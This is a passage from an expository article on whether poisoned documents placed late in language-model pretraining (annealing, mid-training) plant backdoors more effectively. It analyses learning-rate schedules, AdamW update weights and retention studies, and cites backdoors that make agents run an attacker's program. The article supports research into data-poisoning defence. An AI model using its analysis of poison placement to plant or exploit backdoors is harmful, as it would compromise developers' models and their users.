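# Poisoned data in the annealing and mid-training phases of language model pretraining

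## How a pretraining run is divided, and why the position of a poisoned document could matter

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone writes or alters training documents so that a machine-learning model learns a behaviour its developer does not want. Large language models are vulnerable because developers pretrain them on huge collections of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. During pretraining, the first and usually the largest part of building such a model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in running text. This produces a base model, which post-training (instruction, preference and reinforcement training) then turns into an assistant or an agent.

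Towards the end of pretraining, developers usually make each training step smaller, and many also replace much of the web text with a smaller, curated selection. These changes could make a poisoned document at this stage more dangerous than one near the start, or less, and it is not obvious which.

### The training step and the learning rate

A run consists of many thousands of steps. At each step the model reads a batch of text, often a few million tokens, and predicts every token in it. The loss is a number that measures how poor those predictions were. From the loss the training program computes a gradient, which gives, for each of the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output), the direction in which a small change would raise the loss fastest. The program then moves the parameters the opposite way. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay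 Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, write the step as

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ gₜ

Here θₜ is the model's parameters at step t, gₜ is the gradient on that step's batch, and ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets how far one step moves the parameters. In practice, developers use optimisers such as AdamW that rescale the gradient first, but the learning rate still largely determines the size of the step. Luo and colleagues conclude that the learning rate acts as an implicit weight on every training example. If two documents produce the same gradient, but the model reads one at a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁴ and the other at 3×10⁻⁵, the first moves the parameters ten times as far.

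Developers tend to start with a high learning rate and finish with a low one because gradients are noisy. The gradient from one batch is only an estimate. Part of it points towards steady improvement, and the rest reflects which documents happened to be in the batch. Large steps make progress quickly but also amplify the effect of the noise. Small steps let the noise average out, but they shrink the useful movement by the same factor.

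### Learning-rate schedules

A schedule sets the learning rate for each step in advance. Nearly every schedule begins with warmup, a short rise to the peak learning rate. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) puts the usual length of warmup at 0.1% to 0.5% of the steps. Lowering the rate after the peak is called learning-rate decay, and its shape varies between schedules.

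The cosine schedule follows half a wave, slow at both ends and steepest in the middle. With t counted from the end of warmup and T the length of the decay, Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, give it as

ηₜ = η_end + ½ (η_peak − η_end)(1 + cos(πt/T))

With cosine decay, developers have commonly set the final learning rate to a tenth of the peak. An alternative is to lower the rate in a straight line to zero. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found in *Straight to Zero* that, with a well-chosen peak, this linear schedule beat the others they tried, including cosine decay to a tenth of the peak, when the amount of data suited the size of the model.

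Warmup-stable-decay, or WSD, holds the learning rate at its peak for most of the run and then drops it in a short final phase. The developers of the small model *MiniCPM* (2024) proposed it. With a cosine schedule, developers must choose the run's length beforehand, whereas a WSD run can continue at the constant rate for as long as they like and branch into a decay at any time. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), cosine was the earlier standard, and mainstream large-scale projects have since adopted WSD, with constant stretches that often last weeks or months.

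The table compares the schedules for a run of 100,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 3×10⁻⁴, ignoring warmup. The WSD column assumes that the learning rate falls linearly to zero over the last 10% of the steps. All entries are in units of 10⁻⁴.

| Step | Cosine to a tenth of the peak | Linear to zero | WSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.65 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 90,000 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 3.00 |
| 95,000 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 1.50 |
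| 99,000 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

At step 95,000, the WSD run's learning rate is ten times the linear run's and nearly five times the cosine run's. The phrase "late in training" is therefore not very informative without the schedule. Real schedules also often combine several shapes. According to the table of schedules in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-V3 trained at a constant learning rate of 2.2×10⁻⁴ for 10 trillion tokens, then followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of that rate over the next 4.3 trillion. The rate was then held constant in each of two further stages, while the developers lengthened the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once). In the second of these stages, the rate was 7.3×10⁻⁶, a thirtieth of the peak.

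Under WSD, the loss stays rather high while the learning rate is constant and falls sharply once the decay begins. Wen (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explains this by comparing the loss landscape to a river valley. At a high learning rate, the parameters bounce between the slopes while moving quickly downstream. The decay lets them settle towards the river, which reveals progress they had already made. On this account, the drop doesn't prove that late documents teach the model more. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) likewise treats the falling loss curve as a poor guide to where the best data should go.

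### The stages of a run

Annealing is the last part of pretraining, in which the developer lowers the learning rate to zero or close to it, often while training on curated data. Mid-training is a stage between general pretraining and post-training that uses a different, usually curated, data mixture. The model still predicts the next token, but more of the text is well-filtered web pages, code, mathematics, question-and-answer material, synthetic textbooks or long documents.

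Developers use the term "mid-training" for different things. Tu and colleagues note that the developers of Phi-3.5 used it for a phase of multilingual and long-context data, those of Yi-Lightning for a controlled shift in the data distribution, and those of OLMo 2 for a combination of annealing and new data. The stages also have no typical length. According to the overview by Mo and colleagues, MiniCPM's late stage uses 20 billion tokens after 1 trillion of general pretraining, and SmolLM2's annealing uses 1 trillion after 10 trillion. Llama 3's final annealing uses only 40 million tokens out of about 15 trillion.

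Continued pretraining is further training on plain text after the base model's planned run has ended. Tu and colleagues distinguish it from mid-training by intent and continuity. Mid-training is part of the plan for the base model, keeps some of the original data and continues from the earlier learning rate, while continued pretraining may do none of this and risks eroding general abilities. The learning rate difference is only a tendency, since some developers raise the rate again for mid-training.

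### Small steps, curated text and last place

In many pipelines, the learning rate decays and the data mixture changes in the final stage of the run, which no further pretraining follows. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a clear example, in which the developers restart training on domain-specific mixtures after general pretraining and reduce the learning rate linearly to zero. If a document in such a stage had an unusual effect on the model, that run alone would not show whether the cause was the low learning rate, the curated text around it or the lack of later training, but other runs separate these three factors.

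The learning rate can decay while the data stay the same. Mo and colleagues list GPT-3 and LLaMA 2 as models without separate pretraining stages, and both used a cosine schedule that lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak.

The mixture can also change while the learning rate is constant. *SmolLM2* (2025) kept the rate at its peak of 5×10⁻⁴ for 10 trillion tokens and changed the mixture twice during that period, adding mathematics, which the first stage lacked. The rate fell only in the last trillion tokens. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on Portuguese-language models, describes a similar arrangement. It used one new mixture of about 140 billion tokens at the peak rate and another of about 74 billion tokens, with more Portuguese, during the decay.

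The learning rate can rise again late in training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters to study how text about AI affects a model's behaviour. The learning rate fell from 3×10⁻⁴ to 1.2×10⁻⁵ over 500 billion tokens of general pretraining. Mid-training on another 50 billion tokens then began with a fresh warmup to 2.25×10⁻⁴ over roughly 120 steps, after which the rate fell to zero. The learning rate for a document just after this warmup was therefore almost nineteen times the rate for a document at the end of general pretraining. The context window and the data mixture changed at the same boundary, so comparing the two stages can't isolate the effect of the learning rate. Apple's foundation model also had a second warmup, according to Tu and colleagues.

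Finally, a developer can put text last without decaying the learning rate. Luo and colleagues keep the rate constant and average the parameters of the last few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, which reduces noise without shrinking the updates. *Puro-2B* (2026) adopts the idea in part. Its recipe decays the rate, then returns to a late checkpoint, trains from there at a fixed rate and averages six checkpoints. Its stated reason is that, under a normal decay, the model trains on the best data when its updates have become small. The updates from a poisoned document in that position would also be small.

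### What an attacker plants and how researchers count it

A poisoned document is a training document that someone has written or altered to make the model learn a behaviour its developer does not want. Most experiments on poisoned pretraining data concern backdoors, which are unwanted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd string of characters. Ordinary testing can therefore miss them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, used backdoors that make a model produce gibberish or switch from English to German. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a more harmful backdoor, which makes a command-line agent download and run an attacker's program.

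The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour. Two ASR figures are comparable only if the researchers counted successes in the same way. In their main results, Hu and colleagues give each prompt 32 attempts and count a success if any one of them produces the harmful command, which yields a higher ASR than a single attempt would. For the gibberish backdoor, Souly and colleagues instead measure how much the text's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable it is, rises after the trigger.

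The poison count is the number of poisoned documents the model trains on, as opposed to their share of the data. A fixed share requires more poisoned text as the corpus grows. A share of 0.1% is 100 million tokens in a corpus of 100 billion, but 10 billion tokens in a corpus of 10 trillion, which is a lot for an outsider to plant. Souly and colleagues argue for measuring poison by count because they found that about the same number of poisoned documents sufficed for models of very different sizes.

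### The question in exact form

The number of poisoned documents needed to reach a fixed target ASR in the released model may depend on when the model sees them. Let p be the position in pretraining, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and let N(p) be the smallest number of poisoned documents that reaches the target when the model sees them around p. The model, clean data, learning-rate schedule, kind of poison and counting rule are held fixed. If N(p) falls as p approaches 1, an attacker needs fewer documents late in the run. If it is flat, position does not matter, and if it rises, the end of the run is comparatively safe. The schedule is held fixed because the answer may well differ between schedules.

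We specify the "released" model because users encounter the model only after post-training, and testing the base model can overstate or understate a backdoor's effect. Post-training may weaken or remove a backdoor, but it may also make the backdoor more active. Hu and colleagues saw little of their backdoor in the base models, which had not yet learned the deployed agent's chat format, and much more after instruction training on that format.

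An outside attacker does not normally choose p. Hu and colleagues assume that poisoned documents land at random positions, in which case what matters to the attacker is roughly the average of N(p) over the whole run. The developer decides which sources come last in training, so the shape of N(p) matters mainly for how carefully the developer should check those sources.

### Acquisition and retention

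Two effects move N(p) in opposite directions. The model sees less clean text after a late poisoned document, so there is less training that could overwrite what it learned from that document. But if the learning rate decays during training, a late document also changes the model less.

The effects are not independent, because the clean updates that would erase a poisoned one also shrink as the learning rate falls. In the table's linear schedule, the last 10% of the steps contain only 1% of the run's summed learning rate. A document at step 90,000 gets a tenth of the peak learning rate, but the parameters hardly move afterwards to undo its effect. For the AdamW optimiser, a single coefficient, the update weight of a step in the final parameters, captures much of this balance.

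Both effects are visible with harmless data. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports experiments in which a 630-million-parameter model, already pretrained on 200 billion tokens of web text, was trained on about 21 billion more tokens. A fixed share of these tokens, 10% in one setting, was mathematics. The researchers either saved all the mathematics for the end or mixed it with web text earlier. When the learning rate fell throughout this stage, the earlier mixture gave the lower final loss on mathematics. When the rate stayed constant and nothing else changed, saving all the mathematics for the end did better. This reversal is good evidence that both effects are real. It does not settle which effect is stronger for poisoned data, since 2 billion tokens of mathematics scored by loss are very different from a few hundred documents that teach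 a response to a trigger.

The model's state may also matter. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that sensitivity to poison that makes a model produce gibberish or switch into French changes during training as well as with model size. N(p) might therefore vary even at a constant learning rate.

The effect of poisoned documents on the finished model depends on both acquisition and retention. Acquisition is how readily the model learns a behaviour from the data, measured immediately after it sees the data. Retention is how much of that behaviour remains after further training on clean data. Suppose 200 poisoned documents halfway through a run immediately raise the ASR to 80%, and the clean second half lowers it to 20%. Suppose the same 200 documents near the end raise the ASR only to 50%, but it is still 45% when training stops. The late documents do more damage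 to the finished model, even though acquisition was better in the middle of the run. If the late documents had raised the ASR to only 15%, they would have done less damage than the earlier ones, even with perfect retention.

Testing a checkpoint immediately after poisoning it therefore measures only acquisition. To measure retention, researchers can bring a backdoor to full strength and then train on clean text. To measure N(p) itself, they would have to train a model to the end, including post-training, for each combination of position and poison count, which is expensive. Souly and colleagues cite the cost of full runs as their reason for using stored checkpoints of an existing model in their experiments on the order of poisoned data.

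## How much each training step counts in the final model

A poisoned document's effect on the final model depends on how much of the change it makes to the parameters remains when training stops. For AdamW, the optimiser most developers use for pretraining, a little algebra gives this amount for any learning-rate schedule. Wang and Aitchison (2024) showed in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* that the parameters are an average of past updates. Shane Bergsma and colleagues extended this in *Straight to Zero* to learning rates that change during the run. Bergsma, Nolan Dey and Joel Hestness, of the chip company Cerebras, then tested it in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*. They measured how well finished models fit each part of their own training data, and moved blocks of code and mathematics to different points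 in training to see where these helped most.

### The update weight

AdamW does two things at each step. It shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero, which engineers call weight decay, and it adds an update based on recent gradients:

θₜ = (1 − ηₜλ) θₜ₋₁ − ηₜuₜ

Here λ is the strength of the weight decay, which developers typically set to 0.1. The term uₜ is a running average of the gradients, divided by the square root of a running average of their squares. Now write αₜ for the product ηₜλ, and xₜ for −uₜ/λ. The same equation becomes

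θₜ = (1 − αₜ) θₜ₋₁ + αₜxₜ

This is the formula for an exponential moving average, in which each new value combines most of the old value with a small share of the newest input. Here the inputs are updates and the running average is the model.

After two steps, the parameters are

θ₂ = (1 − α₂)(1 − α₁) θ₀ + (1 − α₂) α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

Every further step multiplies everything before it by another factor just below 1. At the last step, T, the update from step i therefore enters the final parameters with the coefficient

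cᵢ = ηᵢλ ∏_{j>i} (1 − ηⱼλ)

This is the update weight. The weights of all the updates, plus whatever share the random starting parameters keep, add up to 1.

Suppose α is 0.1 at each of three steps. The last update has a weight of 0.1, the second 0.09 and the first 0.081, while the starting parameters have a weight of 0.729. If the learning rate halves for the third step, the last update's weight drops to 0.05, and the weights of the second and first rise to 0.095 and 0.0855. Learning rate decay thus flattens the weights. Bergsma and colleagues see this as one of the main reasons decay works, since averaging over more updates cancels more gradient noise.

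With a constant learning rate, an update loses a fraction ηλ of its weight at every later step, so after 1/(ηλ) steps about 37% of it remains. This number of steps is the AdamW timescale. Dividing it by the length of the run gives

τ = 1/(ηλT)

where η is the peak learning rate if the rate varies. For the 100,000-step run in the earlier table of schedules, with a peak of 3×10⁻⁴ and a weight decay of 0.1, the timescale is about 33,000 steps and τ is 0.33. With the same settings, a run of a million steps would have a τ of 0.033. Longer runs have a shorter memory relative to their length, unless the developer adjusts the settings to compensate.

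Wang and Aitchison recommend such an adjustment. In their experiments with image classifiers and a 124-million-parameter language model, the best timescale, measured in passes through the data, stayed roughly the same as the dataset grew. For language models trained on a single pass through their data, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness point to results in which the best τ falls as the number of training tokens per parameter rises. On that evidence, early data should count for relatively less in small models trained on very large amounts of text, which are now common.

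The algebra has an important gap because it treats the updates as fixed inputs, when each one depends on the parameters at the time. If a developer removed one poisoned document from the data, every later update would change slightly, and the update weight doesn't include those changes. Bergsma and colleagues acknowledge this but keep the formula because it helps predict experimental results.

### A worked example

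Let s be the position in the run, from 0 to 1, and let the learning rate fall in a straight line from its peak to zero, without warmup. The rate at s is then η(1 − s). Because ηλ is tiny, the product in the update weight is very close to an exponential of minus the summed ηλ of the remaining steps, and for this schedule that sum is (1 − s)²/2τ. So

c(s) ∝ (1 − s) · exp(−(1 − s)²/2τ)

The first factor is the size of the step at s, and the second is the fraction of it that remains after the later steps. They correspond roughly to acquisition and retention. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − s)² = τ, so the weight peaks at s = 1 − √τ.

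At a timescale of τ = 0.1, relative weight peaks 68% of the way through the run. A step at 95% has a weight of 0.05 × exp(−0.0125), or 0.049, and a step at 50% has 0.5 × exp(−1.25), or 0.143, so the late step weighs about 0.34 times as much as the middle one. At τ = 0.02, the peak moves to 86%. The late step has a weight of 0.05 × exp(−0.0625), or 0.047, and the middle one has 0.5 × exp(−6.25), which is less than 0.001, so the late step weighs about 49 times as much. With the same schedule and the same two positions, the shorter timescale raises the ratio by a factor of about 140.

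If the learning rate instead stays constant for 90% of the run and then falls linearly to zero, again with τ = 0.1, a step at the start of the decay has a relative weight of exp(−0.5), or 0.61. That is about 55 times the weight of a step at the midpoint of the run, which is exp(−4.5), or 0.011. At 99% of the run, the learning rate is a tenth of its peak and the relative weight is 0.1, about a sixth of the weight at the start of the decay.

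An entry of 1 in the table means that a step has an even share of the total weight. The last column is the combined share of all steps in the final tenth of the run.

| Schedule | Step at 50% | Step at 90% | Step at 95% | Step at 99% | Final tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear to zero, τ = 0.1 | 1.43 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 4.9% |
| Linear to zero, τ = 0.02 | 0.048 | 3.89 | 2.35 | 0.50 | 22% |
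| Cosine to a tenth of the peak, τ = 0.1 | 1.47 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 10% |
| Constant, then linear to zero from 90%, τ = 0.1 | 0.111 | 6.07 | 4.41 | 1.00 | 39% |

Under linear decay to zero, the final tenth of the run carries 4.9% or 22% of the update weight, well above its 1% share of the summed learning rate, because little training comes after it. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness show that the update weights take the shape of the learning-rate schedule as weight decay approaches zero, so the final tenth's share of the update weight would then approach 1%.

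Under the constant schedule, training steps count very unequally in the final model. While the learning rate stays at its peak, each stretch of training steadily displaces the effect of earlier ones. The stretch just before the decay also gets full-sized steps, but only small steps follow it, so less of its effect is displaced.

### Measuring what the finished model retains

The update weight says how much of an update is left in the parameters. It doesn't say whether the update still does anything useful there. To find out, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness took finished models, froze them, and computed their loss on their own training batches in the original order. The result is the re-evaluation curve:

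L_re(t) = L(Bₜ; θ_T)

where Bₜ is the batch from step t and θ_T is the final set of parameters. The batches are random draws from one mixture, so on average none is easier than another. If a model retained everything equally well, the curve would be flat. Where it dips, the model fits those batches better because of when it saw them, and where the model has forgotten a batch, its loss is about the same as on text it has never seen. Since the test comes at the end of the run, a dip reflects acquisition and retention together.

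The researchers computed nearly 600 of these curves, for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. When they changed the batch size, learning rate or weight decay in ways that gave the same τ, the curves had nearly the same shape. A larger τ moved the lowest point earlier. With the same τ and 20 training tokens per parameter, a 3.3-billion-parameter model produced almost the same curve as a 111-million-parameter model, although training it took about a thousand times more computation.

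Training on more tokens per parameter made the dip shallower and moved it slightly later. Very large batches also made it shallower. In both cases a single batch affects the finished model less, which is mildly reassuring for developers who train small models on trillions of tokens.

Bergsma and colleagues had already run a version of this test in *Straight to Zero*, on 610-million-parameter models trained with different schedules. Models whose learning rate stayed constant, or fell only to a tenth of its peak, overfitted strongly to the last batches. The model whose rate fell to zero did not, and the batches it fit best came slightly before the end. This agrees with the table, where a step 99% of the way through training has about ten times as much weight under cosine decay to a tenth of the peak as under linear decay to zero.

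### Why old updates lose their value

Update weights alone do not predict the curves. In one run, the researchers raised and lowered the learning rate several times, which gave the update weights several humps. The late humps appeared clearly as dips in the measured curve, but the early ones had largely faded. The researchers also trained two 3.9-billion-parameter models with the same data, learning rates, weight decay and batch size, and therefore the same update weights. The curve followed the update weights almost throughout training for the model that started from a trained checkpoint, but only near the end for the one that started from random parameters.

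Bergsma, Dey and Hestness explain this with a simple model of the loss. Each batch has its own locally best parameter setting, and the update from that batch moves the model towards it. As training continues, the model's parameters and internal representations change, so the best setting for the old batch changes too, which they call minimiser drift. The old update keeps its full update weight in the average, but it now points towards a setting that no longer suits the batch, and in bad cases it may even raise the loss.

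To account for it, they multiply the update weight by a power of the position in the run. With t running from 0 to 1, their prediction for the shape of the curve is

L̂_re(t) = 1 − c(t)^p · t^m

The researchers fix p at 0.5 and fit m. The larger m is, the longer the predicted curve stays flat before the update weights begin to affect it. The best value of m rises as τ gets shorter, rises a little with more tokens per parameter, and is highest under a constant learning rate, where the model keeps changing quickly until the end of training. A rule for setting m, fitted on 111-million-parameter models, gave curves that correlated at about 98% with the measured ones for models of up to 3.3 billion parameters. A single fixed m, applied to all the 610-million-parameter runs, reached only 84%. The formula predicts well, although its derivation relies on a heavily simplified loss.

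Even modest drift can make the position term reverse the ordering given by update weight alone, under which text near the middle of this run would leave the strongest mark. In the linear schedule with τ = 0.1, a step at 95% had 0.34 times the update weight of a step at 50%, and the square root of that is 0.59. If m is 1, the position term is 1.9 times as large for the later step. The product is 1.1, so the model should already fit the late batch slightly better. With an illustrative larger value of m = 5, the position term is about 25 times as large for the later step, and the product is about 15. The predicted low point is then just beyond 90% of the run, compared with 68% by update weight alone.

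### Where code and mathematics helped most

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness tested whether the low point of the curve is also the best place for useful data by training 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens each. Of these, 45 billion came from a general mixture without GitHub code, and 5 billion came from a mixture with 30% GitHub code. For each of three schedules, they trained ten models, each with the code-rich tokens in a different tenth of the run. They measured the final loss on held-out text from the code mixture. They did not test the models right after the code-rich tokens, so the results combine how much each model learned from those tokens with how much it retained.

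Under all three schedules, the best tenth was the one where the re-evaluation curve was lowest. The most informative schedule was a step drop, which kept the learning rate at its peak for 70% of the run and then cut it at once to a hundredth of that. The loss on new batches fell quickly after the drop, but the best place for the code was before it. The slides for *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* put the point of best retention right before the drop. An update made just after the drop has only about a hundredth of the weight of one made just before, and later training at the lower rate hardly reduces the earlier update's effect.

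When the learning rate decayed linearly to zero, the data worked best in the last tenth of training. The batch size, learning rate and weight decay of these runs give a τ of about 0.10. If only update weights mattered, the best place would have been around 70% of the way through training, so the result is good evidence that drift matters too. The curve turned upwards at the end, as the learning rate approached zero. A shorter block of data might therefore have done better slightly before the final steps, but the ten-way split was too coarse to show this.

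The researchers also trained models on the same code-rich tokens spread evenly over the whole run. Under each schedule, this even mixture beat all but the best of the ten concentrated placements. Concentrating the tokens or placing them late was therefore not an advantage in itself.

They also scored the same models on the general mixture, where loss was highest when code had replaced general text at the low point of the curve. The model best retains text seen at that position, whatever the text is, so replacing general text there raises that loss more.

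Other groups have found the same dependence on the schedule. Luo and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, sorted from worst to best by an automatic quality score. At a constant learning rate, the sorted order clearly beat a random one, but the advantage shrank as they lengthened the decay or lowered its endpoint. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes four runs covering two schedules, each with and without extra curated data in the last 10% of training. The extra data gave the best score of the four with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, but slightly lowered the score with a cosine schedule. Four runs are weak evidence, but the update weights in the table offer a possible explanation. At τ = 0.1, the final tenth of training carries 39% of the update weight under a late linear decay and 10% under cosine.

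*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* reports the most systematic search, with more than 250 runs. In 19 sweeps, the researchers kept the data order fixed and varied when the learning rate began to decay. The best result always came from holding the rate at its peak until well after the new data was introduced, then lowering it over the last 10% to 40% of the steps that included that data. Starting the decay as soon as the new data was introduced gave worse results, as did never decaying at all. The sweeps used their own models and data, and the results are consistent with the benefit of taking large steps on the valuable text and then finishing with a short period of smaller ones.

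Bergsma, Dey and Hestness also tried their method in continued pretraining. They took a 3.9-billion-parameter model that had trained on 900 billion tokens, with its learning rate ending at zero, then raised the rate again and trained it on 18 billion more. Of these, 1.3 billion came from a mixture rich in mathematics, presented as a single block. One version placed the block at the end, as is usual, and the other started it about 60% of the way through the extra training, where the re-evaluation curve was low. The earlier placement gave lower loss on held-out mathematics at all three learning rates they tried. The differences were small, as one would expect when the block makes up 0.14% of all the model's training tokens.

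At the highest of the three learning rates, the model fitted its own training batches best, including the inserted mathematics, but its loss on new mathematical text was worse than the original model's. The researchers suspect that the high rate pushed the model towards memorising. A milder version of the problem had appeared when they compared the three schedules, where positions with similar re-evaluation losses could give different results on held-out code. The curve is a good guide to position within one run, but its depth does not show which of two schedules makes data more effective.

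### From ordinary text to a backdoor

If a poisoned document changes the update at step i, that change enters the final parameters with weight cᵢ, as a change from any other document would. There is some direct evidence that the curves also apply to unusual text. In the 3.9-billion-parameter tests, the loss on ordinary batches at a given position almost perfectly predicted the loss on the mathematics inserted there.

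The re-evaluation curve is arguably more relevant to poisoning than the placement tests are. All its batches come from one mixture, so nearly everything in one batch also appears in others, and a dip in the curve shows what the model retains from a particular batch beyond that shared content. What poison teaches is likewise not taught by anything else in the corpus. The placement tests instead measure how well 5 billion tokens of code teach a model to predict other code.

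But the curve measures only how well the model fits the exact documents it read. For most backdoors, the trigger also has to work in prompts the model has never seen. A better fit to training text doesn't always carry over to new text of the same kind, since the model trained at the highest learning rate improved on the first and got worse on the second. Even for plain memorisation the evidence is indirect, because Bergsma, Dey and Hestness didn't test whether their models could recite training passages.

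If a backdoor's strength were simply the sum of the update weights of its documents, the required number N(p) would be proportional to 1/c(p). In the example of a constant learning rate with a late decay, N(p) would differ by a factor of 55 between the midpoint of the run and the start of the decay, and drift would widen the gap. An effect that large should be easy to see in poisoning experiments.

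The effect of an update's weight may well not appear in an attack's success rate, because success rate can change abruptly, whereas average loss changes smoothly as data placement improves. A backdoor may stay almost invisible until the model has trained on enough poisoned examples, then work nearly every time. Far above that threshold, an update weight three times smaller might make no detectable difference, but near it a small change could decide whether the attack works at all. Also, once the model predicts the harmful continuation well, further poisoned copies produce only small gradients, wherever they appear in training.

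Poisoned documents would also be much rarer than the code-rich text in the placement tests, which filled every batch for almost 5,000 steps in a row. If a few hundred poisoned documents were scattered at random, most would be the only one among a million tokens of clean text, and the clean text would dominate the update. However, AdamW divides each parameter's update by the usual size of that parameter's gradients. Parameters that respond mainly to an unusual trigger rarely get a gradient, so when they do, the step may be relatively large.

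The drift term is also uncertain for poisoned data. Its exponent comes from ordinary text, where later batches keep reworking the same features. If no clean document contains the trigger, later data doesn't directly train the model to respond to it differently, so the backdoor might fade more slowly than the curves imply. It could also fade faster if it depends on internal features that the model later reorganises. The re-evaluation experiments cannot show which is true, because they contain no text with such a trigger.

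Small steps may not always have a small effect on the final model. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) tested repetition of a limited set of high-quality text under several learning-rate schedules. The earlier the rate began to decay, the fewer repetitions were needed to worsen validation loss, and a constant rate allowed the most repetitions. The paper suggests, but does not directly test, that a model can fit repeated samples more closely at a low learning rate because there is less noise to obscure their details. Poisoned documents for one backdoor resemble one another far more than ordinary pages do, so if this is right, a model could learn late poison better than its update weight implies.

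One reason to place good data late in training does not apply to poison. In *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified model in which better data means only less noise in the examples. With a constant learning rate and batch size, the best data should come last, because noise from the final steps has no time to average out and cleaner examples add less of it. A poisoned document works by adding a signal of its own rather than by reducing noise, so it gains nothing from this mechanism. A developer's success with curated text at the end of a run would therefore not by itself show that poison is more potent there.

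Bergsma, Dey and Hestness briefly discuss unwanted data. They suggest studying whether developers could reduce how much of it a model retains by keeping biased or otherwise undesirable text away from the low point of the curve. They did not test this, and it would work only for text the developer already suspects.

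## How long a model keeps what it saw once

The update weight does not include a document's effect on later updates. To measure the full effect, a researcher would have to remove the document from its step, repeat the rest of the run with the same batches in the same order, and compare the two final models. Doing this for thousands of documents takes far too much compute with a language model. Researchers instead estimate the result mathematically, or insert known text at a known step and measure how quickly its effect fades.

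### Tracing one document through the later steps

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, took the mathematical route, with a method they call data value embedding. Suppose a run had skipped document z at step s. They approximate the resulting rise in the final model's loss on a test text v as

rise(v) ≈ ηₛ ∇ℓ(θ_T, v)ᵀ [∏_{k>s} (I − ηₖHₖ)] ∇ℓ(θₛ, z)

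The formula's last term is the document's gradient at the step when the model trained on it. Multiplying that gradient by the learning rate ηₛ gives the change the document made to the parameters. Each later step k multiplies the change by (I − ηₖHₖ), where I is the identity matrix and Hₖ is the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the loss on that step's batch. The gradient on the test text at the end of the run then shows whether the surviving change helps the model predict that text.

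The update weight is also multiplied at each step, but by the single number 1 − ηλ, which shrinks a change equally in every direction. The matrix shrinks it mainly in the directions where later batches have large gradients, so a document loses influence fastest when similar text follows it. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early page about quantum computing, which has little influence on the final model if many such pages follow, but keeps its influence if it is one of only a few. This supports the earlier suggestion that a backdoor might fade slowly, although they did not test poisoned text.

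They checked the method on image classifiers small enough to retrain. For a small convolutional network, they removed each of 100 training images in turn from a single pass through the data, and the method's estimated ranking of the images had a correlation of 0.82 with the true ranking.

They then trained Pythia-410M, a 410-million-parameter model from an openly published family, on 1% of the Pile, a public text collection of about 300 billion tokens. A batch's average influence on held-out text was very high during the 2,000 warmup steps and low through the early and middle parts of the run, then rose gradually until the end. GPT-2 showed the same three periods.

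Wang and colleagues divided each score by the learning rate at that step to compare batches fairly. The resulting score depends on the size of the document's gradient and the share of the change that survived later training, but not on the learning rate when the model saw the document. The late rise is thus mostly a retention effect, since fewer and smaller steps follow a late batch. Multiplying by the learning rate again gives the batch's actual effect. Because the learning rate was falling under their cosine schedule, the rise may then shrink or disappear.

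Influence does not always rise at the end of training. It did not rise when a pretrained GPT-2 was trained further on the Pile. It did rise when the model was trained for three passes over a smaller collection of Wikipedia text, probably because of overfitting.

### Why warmup complicates the picture

Wang and colleagues found that batches at the start of a long run had the most influence. They attribute this to gradients, which are very large at first and shrink quickly. The earliest batches lose much of their influence as training goes on, but they start with so much that they stay above later ones. Going by update weight alone, the start should hardly matter. In the earlier example with a constant learning rate and a late decay, a full-sized step at the very beginning has about 1/8,000 of the weight of a step at the start of the decay.

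If poison followed this pattern, the rule that later data counts more would be wrong for part of the run. N(p), the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs, could be low at the start and end of the run and highest somewhere in between.

I would not apply the result directly to poison. The calculation assumes plain gradient descent, but the run used AdamW, which rescales updates so that a gradient ten times larger does not produce a step ten times larger. The scores also divide out the learning rate, so they don't reflect how small it is for much of warmup. Most importantly, the test used ordinary held-out text. Early batches teach a model what nearly all text has in common, which is very different from teaching it one unusual response.

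Warmup does seem to matter for ordinary text, since a direct training test supports this. Wang and colleagues trained the model on batches chosen for their resemblance to validation text, but only during certain periods. Choosing batches only in the initial high-influence period gave about half the improvement of choosing them throughout training. Choosing them in the first 2,000 steps and again after step 20,000 gave 96% of the full improvement.

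They give only one example for specific content. They tested a GPT-2 model on a passage about a military video game that was also in its training data. After the first pass through the data, the training text with the most influence on that test was a different passage, about the history of a war. The exact copy had appeared during the low-influence period.

### What the older experiments found

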